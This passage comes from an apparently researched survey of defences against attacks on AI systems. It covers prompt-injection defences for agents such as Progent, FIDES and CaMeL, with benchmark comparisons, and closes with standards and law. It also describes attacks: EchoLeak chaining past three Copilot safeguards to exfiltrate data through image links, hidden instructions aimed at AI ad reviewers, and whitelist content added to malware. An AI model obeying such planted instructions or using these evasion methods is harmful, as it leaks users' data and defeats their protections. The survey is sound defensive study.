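Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, make the list depend on the task. A language model writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments, and ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

| What the agent has read | Change to the rules | Approval |
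|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | – |
| Alice's list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack | Needed |
| The user's Slack name | Allow posts only to that name | Automatic |
| An email with a planted request to forward the inbox | None, or a proposal to allow sending email | Needed |

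A logic solver compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow any call that the old ones blocked, the change needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. So even if the planted email fools both the agent and the model that writes the rules, the agent can't send the inbox without that approval. Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Hofer and colleagues also used, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

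This protection depends heavily on the approver, who has to judge which request is legitimate when Alice's list and the planted email both arrive as email and ask for new permissions. Approving every change automatically removes the protection. Progent also checks only tool calls, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out, so a planted sentence can still make the agent's written summary misleading.

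### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and uses the labels to decide what the agent may do with it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that uses two kinds of label. One records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result is labeled untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. Before any action that matters, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy, such as "don't email outsiders after reading untrusted text".

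Applied without refinement, this makes an agent almost useless, because after a single email from a stranger, everything counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in a variable. The main model sees only the variable's name but can still pass its contents to a tool. If the main model needs to know something about the text, a second model with no tools reads it and answers in a restricted format, such as yes or no. An injection might make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain a stranger's email address or a new command.

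Hiding untrusted text from an agent works well when the agent's steps don't depend on what the text says, as when a user asks it to forward a report to a manager. If the steps do depend on the text, as when the user asks it to complete a to-do list, the agent can't do the task without reading at least some of it.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Injections succeeded when the policy checks were off, so the labels protect the agent only if the policies are right. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, hiding the text reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

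### CaMeL and the document for Bob

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also tracks where data came from, but it fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that it seemed an important advance.

Simon Willison explains the design using a request in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose an attacker has added a false address for Bob to the notes.

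1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and emails it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and labels their contents as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the notes. The planted line fools it, and it returns the attacker's address.
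4. The interpreter stores the address and keeps the label that shows where it came from.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy. For example, the recipient's address must come from the user, or the recipient must already have permission to read the document. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

The policy check in step 5 stops this attack. Fixing the plan in step 1 would stop an attack in which the planted line told the assistant to forward the whole inbox, because the program has no such step. An earlier design by Willison had the two models but not the labels, so it would have sent the document to the attacker.

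The policy tracks where each address came from, not which one is Bob's. Bob's real address is in the same notes, so if he doesn't already have permission to read the document, the assistant will also block the honest request or ask the user to approve it. A user who has approved twenty honest requests may well approve the attacker's too.

The policy also has to check the right things. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such systems, includes a proof that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value labelled as trusted. But in one of its examples, the policy checks only an email's subject and body. It lets through an email with an untrusted recipient, so it would not have protected the document.

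### What remains, and how many tasks are lost

Several attacks on CaMeL remain possible:

- The attacker can change the document's name in the notes, so that Bob gets the wrong document, if Bob has permission to read it.
- A planted falsehood can end up in a summary that the user believes. CaMeL's designers did not try to prevent this.
- The user may paste text from a malicious page into the request, and CaMeL treats the request as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this among three gaps in the design.
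- The program's behaviour can reveal private data indirectly. If it opens a web page only when a private message contains a certain word, the owner of the page learns whether the word was there. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general type.

The designers reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks using OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens, as Narisetty and colleagues relate. The losses in *AutoDojo* were much larger:

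| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% |

These agents lost between about a third and three-fifths of the tasks they could otherwise do. The models are smaller than o3, and writing a complete program before seeing any data is difficult, so a stronger model would probably lose fewer. *AutoDojo* also left out one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, an earlier study found that CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. CaMeL also needs someone to write detailed policies for each new set of tools.

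### Ten defences against the same attacker

*AutoDojo* compared ten defences on 57 user tasks and 389 combinations of a task and an attacker's goal. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, the easiest of the five models to attack:

| Defence | What it does | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Tells the model not to obey tool results | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
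| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as untrusted | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filters | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | Filters | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans the tool calls, and has a model check departures | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
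| ROPE | Blocks sensitive details from untrusted text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and tracks data | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive attack sometimes succeeded less often than the fixed one because its injections had to be new. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two success rates is the fairer measure. By that measure, the four defences that limit actions let through at most 8.2% of attacks, while every filter let through at least 15.4%. Adaptive attacks on DRIFT succeeded more than twice as often as fixed ones, perhaps because DRIFT relies partly on a language model's judgement while the agent runs.

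ROPE seems to offer the best balance between security and completed tasks, but some of the same researchers developed it, so an independent test would be useful. Progent reduced task completion only slightly on this benchmark, but on AgentDyn, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% of tasks without Progent, 6.7% with it, and 43.3% with ROPE.

The choice of model mattered as much as the defence. Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence completed 70.2% of tasks, and the adaptive attack succeeded 1.8% of the time. Adding CaMeL lowered attack success to 0.5% but reduced task completion by nearly 30 percentage points. For a low-stakes assistant, that's probably a bad trade. However, the attack used only six rounds of search, and Google's swarm of attacking agents shows how much more a larger search can find. A bank would have reason to accept the lower completion rate, since a larger search doesn't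 help an attacker add a step to CaMeL's fixed program.

### How thoroughly have researchers attacked the limits on actions?

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that developers had tested action limits mostly on fixed attacks, the same way filters were tested before adaptive attacks broke them. The team works for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools that limit agents' actions, so the warning goes somewhat against its interest.

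An adaptive test of one system, Progent, used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The attack tried to get the model that writes Progent's rules to allow a harmful action by presenting it as a routine step that someone had already authorised.

| | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, fixed attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, fixed attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

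Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the milder wording they chose to get past the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. In one of the three groups of tasks, no attacks succeeded even without a defence, so that group added nothing to the comparison. The defence also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

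They didn't test CaMeL, FIDES or any other system, and they didn't test stronger models or attacks that use gradients. The most important omission is probably an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow. If the user has asked the agent to pay a bill, the rules have to allow a payment, and the attacker only needs to change the payee. *AutoDojo* included some attacks like this, which makes its results for CaMeL and ROPE more reassuring, but its attacker didn't know which defence it faced.

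Neither study tests an attack that develops slowly. For example, an agent might save a planted sentence to its long-term memory and act on it weeks later, in a conversation that contains no untrusted text. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

### Is a perfect guardrail mathematically impossible?

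Vassilev (2025), who works at NIST, the US agency for technical standards, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. In June 2026, NIST (2026) promoted the result as a mathematical proof that supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating.

The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns a checker that accepts a statement only if given a valid proof of it. An example is the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the guardrails block.

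1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, but infinitely many blocked prompts, because anyone can make a harmful prompt longer. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify it for at least one of them. Then someone could write a program that goes through all the prompts and proofs in order, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
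3. This program can be short. If n is a million, writing n takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000.
4. A program of about 10,020 bits would then output a prompt that, according to a valid proof, no program under a million bits can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

The argument is sound as a result about proofs, but it doesn't support the conclusion about security. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev also defines x as a prompt that the guardrails already block, so the proof never produces a prompt that gets past them.

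A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample. It is useless, but no adversarial prompt gets through, and the theorem still applies to it. The same is true of an agent that accepts only ten fixed commands. A proof that some attack always succeeds would have to use the fact that a useful system must accept a wide range of ordinary language, and the theorem's proof doesn't use that fact.

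Vassilev gives a second version of the proof for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a table could list the right decision for each. The table would be too large to build, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. But its size is a practical obstacle, and the second proof relies on the same statement about program length.

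The conclusion may still be true of any filter that allows normal conversation, because people can disguise a request in endless ways. The record of broken defences is better evidence for this than the theorem, and it is reason enough to keep monitoring and updating guardrails, as NIST recommends.

Even a valid proof that some attack exists would be little help in estimating how hard it is to find. Suppose that one prompt in a trillion gets past a guardrail, and attackers can only guess. At 1,000 guesses a second, they would need about 32 years on average. With a search method that finds such a prompt in 300 queries, they would need less than a second. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find an attack, and that new rules can make their work harder. A defender can therefore gain a lot from an update that makes attacks harder to find, even if it never eliminates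 them.

Vassilev's list of guardrails also includes limits on actions, such as approval steps. These limits can work even when an adversarial prompt goes undetected. For example, an agent with no means of sending money can't send any, even if it tries to follow a prompt telling it to.

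## Do real attackers use these methods?

Spammers and malware writers evade machine-learning filters every day, and AI companies accuse competitors of copying their models through millions of queries. But researchers who have looked for a criminal attack that used gradients to fool a deployed model have not found one. Attackers mostly use simpler methods, and researchers disagree about how long those will be enough.

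### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, was one of the co-authors. In the usual game, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small budget. Well over fifty papers had followed these rules. Gilmer and colleagues asked what real attackers have to preserve when they alter an input:

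| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of the original | No convincing example found |
| The content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An unsuspicious appearance | Walking past guards in a disguise that defeats face recognition |
| Some payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

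People watching a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with odd cropping or video filmed off someone's television. A subtler change might go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who can't find one will use an obvious one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

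Gilmer and colleagues criticized only papers that claim to improve security by defending against small changes. They exempted earlier work on spam, malware and intrusion detection, and research that studies small changes for scientific reasons.

They also questioned the usual assumption that the defender commits to a model and must then withstand anything the attacker tries. The operator of a spam filter, for example, can retrain it after seeing a new attack. A detector that fails against adaptive attacks might therefore still be useful against attacks already in circulation, a possibility not covered in the papers that showed how to defeat such detectors.

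### What attackers did to a phishing detector

At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tried to check this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI systems. They then got data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords.

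In that month, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at 100 pages that seemed evasive and found techniques that had been around for decades.

The sample may understate how sophisticated attackers are. It contained only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A good gradient attack can make a model confidently wrong, and the Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for this. Pages made this way would not have reached the people who review uncertain cases.

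Facebook's layered spam detection also makes many black-box attacks harder. Its first layers block mass activity, including the repeated queries these attacks need. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict depends on several layers and doesn't arrive immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which change affected it. This makes it hard to use an attack like HopSkipJump, which needs hundreds or thousands of clear answers.

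Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team was the first, so fewer queries didn't necessarily mean less work. Research papers rarely consider how much work an attack takes. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 were about adversarial machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

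Apruzzese and his colleagues concede that they can't prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for intrusion detectors, but relies on their work and adds no independent evidence. Attackers can also search without gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out.

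### What companies feared and what they had met

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. They asked which attack would hurt the organisation most. Poisoning came first with 10 votes, then model stealing with 6. Adversarial examples got 2, and adversarial objects in front of a camera got none, perhaps because few of these organisations made cars or drones. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to protect their models. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" compared with phishing and malware.

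Those answers are about worries. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 said yes. Their descriptions were less alarming:

| What the person described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
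| Too little to classify | 9 |

Even the five cases are doubtful. Two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Another involved job applicants who sent many applications to learn what a hiring system favoured. In the most detailed case, workers labelling training data feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or sabotaged the labelling. This was a real poisoning attack, carried out by insiders who didn't need an algorithm. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and online communities, including one for a library of attacks, so the survey can't show how common such incidents are.

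*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a later survey of 271 practitioners, examined how much access outsiders have to AI systems in practice. All six of the attacks it considered, including poisoning, evasion and model stealing, were possible in at least some real settings. But research papers tended to assume that attackers had control of more training data, or could make more queries, than outsiders usually can. The attacks using 250 poisoned documents and purchased expired web domains partly address this criticism, because both require control of only a tiny share of the training data.

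### Who was behind the recorded incidents?

MITRE, an American research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) takes most of its eight case studies from ATLAS. The paper leaves out attacks that people carried out entirely by hand, so its selection should favour technical methods.

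Three of the eight were academic experiments: copying a translation model, fooling face recognition with a printed patch on a hat, and fooling a system that recognises people by voice. In three more, outsiders found weaknesses in a malware filter, a spam filter and the protection of a company's face-recognition data. The seventh was Google's accusation that Microsoft's Bing had copied its search results, which Microsoft denied.

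Only in the eighth case are the attackers known to be criminals. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government face check, then obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. The deepfakes imitated the movements of a live person, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone computed a change to the input to fool the classifier. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys. These measures would have helped more than a robust face classifier.

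The attack on Proofpoint's spam filter more closely resembles those in the research. The filter added information about its verdicts to the emails it processed. Researchers used this information to train a copy of the filter and found messages that fooled both the copy and the original, much as Papernot and colleagues had done with digit classifiers. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because other parts of Proofpoint's system still worked, but their source for that claim is Proofpoint itself.

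The best-known poisoning of a chatbot was done by hand. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay to post racist messages. Tay learned from its conversations, and nobody reviewed what it had learned before it spoke to the next person. Reviewing the incoming data and each updated model would have made the attack much harder.

### A malware filter that trusted harmless text

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used machine learning to detect malicious programs and a whitelist to prevent false alarms on legitimate software. Researchers reverse-engineered the product to find what the whitelist checked for, then added that material to malicious files. The product then classified the files as harmless.

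As with the early spam filters, features typical of harmless inputs could offset those typical of malicious ones. Raff and colleagues call this a rediscovery of the attack that Lowd and Meek studied in 2005.

One possible fix is a classifier in which no feature can lower a program's malware score, so adding text can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. This would probably cause more false alarms, because a legitimate program's normal features couldn't offset a few odd ones. Cylance's own fix reportedly included robust machine learning. Raff and colleagues think this is one of the few cases where such methods were needed, since anyone could buy the product and study it at home.

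The researchers reported the flaw to the company, and Raff and colleagues cite no criminal who used it. Malware writers could more easily use ready-made "packing" tools, which keep a program's code scrambled until it runs. This hides the malware from many antivirus products, and attackers don't have to study the products' classifiers.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could use it to steal confidential data by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how this worked.

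The email contained instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked a question that made Copilot retrieve both the email and confidential material, the answer could include an image whose web address contained the confidential text. The employee's software would load the image automatically, which sent the text to the attacker. Nobody had to click on anything. Microsoft had three safeguards that might have stopped this:

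| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier for planted instructions | The email read like a request to a person |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | It overlooked one way of writing them |
| A list of sites from which images could load | It included a Microsoft service that would contact other sites |

The researchers were able to find a gap in each safeguard separately and then combine the gaps. The underlying problem was that Copilot put a stranger's email and the company's private files into the same input. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, so customers didn't have to do anything. The changes reportedly remove such links and images from outside messages and let organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside email.

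Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known working method of stealing data from a commercial AI product through prompt injection. But researchers developed it, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

EchoLeak also required very little access, since an attacker only needed an employee's email address. A company can protect an internal model from query attacks by not letting outsiders use it, but that doesn't protect an assistant that reads outside email.

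Researchers have continued to find such flaws. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that a researcher had extracted users' data from the chatbot Grok, and that Grok was still leaking it two months after the researcher's warning.

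### Are criminals using prompt injection?

Criminals are trying to use these methods. In December 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks found a scam page selling "military glasses", with hidden instructions for AI systems to approve the advertisement. *Fooling AI Agents*, by the company's research team, Unit 42, describes this as the first reported malicious attempt to get past an AI ad reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked. The company sells protection against these attacks, so that admission is more credible than its statement that criminals are "actively" weaponising them.

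Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases often used in prompt injection. A language model checked the results, and then people did. Most were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems leave a site alone. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners and used none of the advanced methods that researchers had published. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google doesn't say how many there were.

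A search like this can't find attacks that arrive by private email, such as EchoLeak. The archive also leaves out most social media, and searching for known phrases misses injections that look like ordinary text. The results are therefore good evidence about crude attacks on the open web, but much weaker evidence about targeted ones.

Later reports suggest more organised activity. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, although neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated campaign. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another company, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill,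 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August.

### Are the incidents missing, or just not happening yet?

Defenders of the field reply that victims rarely notice or report these attacks. This is plausible, since most of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed couldn't have detected one, and the victim of an attack like EchoLeak might see only a broken image. An almost empty incident database is therefore weak evidence that the attacks are rare. But under-reporting doesn't explain why researchers found mostly simple methods in the phishing pages and Google's scan, where they examined the attackers' own work rather than victims' reports.

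Another reply is that attackers use easy methods now but will switch once those stop working. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the model to become the easiest option eventually if companies improve only their ordinary security. Spammers have adapted before, for instance by moving their text into images. But they moved from one easy trick to another, so this history doesn't show that they will eventually compute gradients.

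Meanwhile, a company has to decide whether a robust model is worth its cost today. Raff and colleagues offer a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through robust training. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as other inputs. The error rates are then

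ordinary: 1 − A + pA  
robust: 1 − A + z.

If all errors are equally harmful, a robust model is better only when the share of inputs that are attacks, multiplied by the standard model's accuracy, is greater than the accuracy lost to robust training. If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, robust training is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. A loss of 8.5 points, the average for robust ImageNet models, would be worthwhile only if at least about 9% of inputs were attacks.

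If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, however, one attack per thousand inputs is enough to justify giving up the same 8.5 points of accuracy. This is why Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for some banks, governments and companies that supply models to others. The calculation overstates the case for robust models, since real ones fail on many attacked inputs and cost more to train.

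The most convincing reason to expect more real attacks is that AI agents raise the reward. Fooling an image classifier seldom earns anyone money, but an agent may hold passwords or make payments. Google also expects attacks to become cheaper as criminals automate their work, and its own attacking agents have shown that language models can write and test prompt injections without a human expert. The criminal attempts of 2026 fit this prediction, though few seem to have worked. They give little reason to expect criminals to start altering pixels, because someone who wants an agent to send money can write instructions for it in ordinary text.

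## How did the research become standards, law and security practice?

Governments and industry groups have turned the research on attacks into taxonomies, checklists and, in the European Union, a legal duty. They took much of their vocabulary from adversarial machine learning, but most of the work they ask for is ordinary computer security. None of the main documents sets a minimum level of robustness for a model.

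### NIST's taxonomy, from 2019 to the 2026 draft

NIST, the US standards agency, has worked on a common set of terms for these attacks since 2019. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) drafted *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which sorted attacks, defences and consequences into a hierarchy based on earlier surveys. Four of the five authors worked for MITRE. NIST never finalised that draft and replaced it with a new one by Oprea and Vassilev (2023), who asked readers which defences were likely to last.

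| Date | Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | IR 8269 | Draft, obsolete since March 2023 |
| March 2023 | AI 100-2, first edition | Final version published in January 2024 |
| March 2025 | AI 100-2, second edition | Final |
| 9 November 2026 | SP 2400-102 | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |

The March 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), treats predictive AI, such as a classifier, separately from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It also gives each type of attack an identifier. Evasion, for example, is NISTAML.022, so a tester and a developer can be sure that they mean the same thing. Most of the categories that Papernot and colleagues used in 2016 are still there:

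| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | NIST, March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Integrity violations, including evasion, backdoors and targeted poisoning | Kept |
| Availability | Availability violations | Kept, with attacks that waste energy or time added |
| Confidentiality of the model and its data, with privacy as a related property | Privacy compromises, including model extraction and membership inference | Merged and renamed |
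| White-box and black-box attackers | White-box and black-box attacks | Kept |
| Altering the training data or the algorithm | Data poisoning and model poisoning | Renamed |
| – | Supply-chain attacks | Added as a class |
| – | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Added |
| – | Misuse violations | Added, for generative AI only |

Combining confidentiality and privacy in one category is a little awkward, because a company loses property rather than privacy when someone copies its model. NIST calls prompt injection "indirect" when a third party plants the instructions. It lists indirect injection under availability, integrity and privacy, since a planted instruction can stop an agent from working, make it do the wrong thing or make it leak data. Direct attacks come from the user and include jailbreaks.

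The section on agent security in the 2025 edition took up less than a page. The new draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a separate index for them, according to NIST (2026). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) still sorted attacks by the stage of the system's life and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The draft uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI", but the meaning is the same. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the older term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the order reuses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. A spam filter therefore counts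 as SI, although outside the US government "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Agencies have applied the order unevenly, and the keywords of NIST's draft still include "artificial intelligence".

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and the 2025 edition does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how an organisation uses the system. Its introduction mentions altered images that made self-driving vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, and systems that misidentified people wearing glasses "in high-security settings". The best-known cases were researchers' experiments, but a reader of the introduction could easily take them for crimes.

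### Two catalogues for security teams

MITRE's ATLAS, which began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, groups attack methods by the attacker's goal at each stage. It takes its design and most of its stages, such as reconnaissance and the removal of stolen data, from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods used in conventional cyberattacks. The two stages specific to AI are getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model. ATLAS therefore includes the methods that Papernot and colleagues studied, but as steps in a longer attack. MITRE keeps updating ATLAS, which sets no threshold that a system must meet.

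OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its ten main risks for language-model applications on 3 August. These are the risks in order, as listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning that an agent has more power to act than is safe
4. Supply-chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
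6. Unbounded consumption of computing resources
7. Misinformation
8. Exposure of hidden context, such as the developer's instructions
9. Weaknesses in the databases from which a system retrieves text
10. Improper handling of the model's output

Poisoning comes directly from adversarial machine learning, and the second risk overlaps with research on memorised training data. Several of the others concern the software around the model. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept the previous edition's ten categories but moved excessive agency up to third. The 2025 edition had dropped model theft as a category, which looks odd now that AI companies report millions of queries meant to copy their models.

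In this edition, OWASP tested the experts' ranking against data for the first time. It describes the data as thousands of real-world AI security incidents, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly empty records that Apruzzese, Raff and their colleagues found. The two sources probably cover different things, since misinformation and excessive agency can cause harm without an attacker. A large number of incidents therefore doesn't show that thousands of people have attacked models.

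### What Europe asks for

ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and to a British government code of practice. An earlier version, which ETSI (2025) announced in April 2025, also had 13 principles, divided into 72 narrower ones.

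ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers AI systems from design to disposal. Developers have to assess threats, protect their infrastructure and supply chain, keep records of data and prompts, install updates, monitor the system and delete it properly. The standard calls only for "appropriate" testing. It lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the reasons AI needs special attention. It cites NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS as useful reading, but an organisation can comply without following either.

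Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, which is probably broad enough to include it.

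The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| Document | Binding? | What it requires on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | No | Nothing; it describes attacks and defences |
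| MITRE ATLAS | No | Nothing; it catalogues attackers' methods |
| OWASP's 2026 list | No | No minimum level; it suggests defences for each risk |
| EN 304 223 | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it | "Appropriate" testing and evaluation |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | An "appropriate" level |

The Act comes closest to requiring a measurement. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the level of robustness for which the provider tested it, but the Act doesn't set a minimum level.

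A regulator could write a measurable rule, such as "the model must label 70% of test images correctly when an attacker may change each colour value by 8/255". The best CIFAR-10 models could meet it. But the rule would not cover larger changes such as cropping, and a provider could pass by testing with a weak attack. A rule for prompt injection would be harder to write. Recent Gemini models resisted almost all the old attacks from a public competition, but even the best of them failed far more often against a swarm of agents that could adapt. The rule would have to specify the attacker's goals, tools and number of attempts, and someone would have to revise it whenever attacking models improved.

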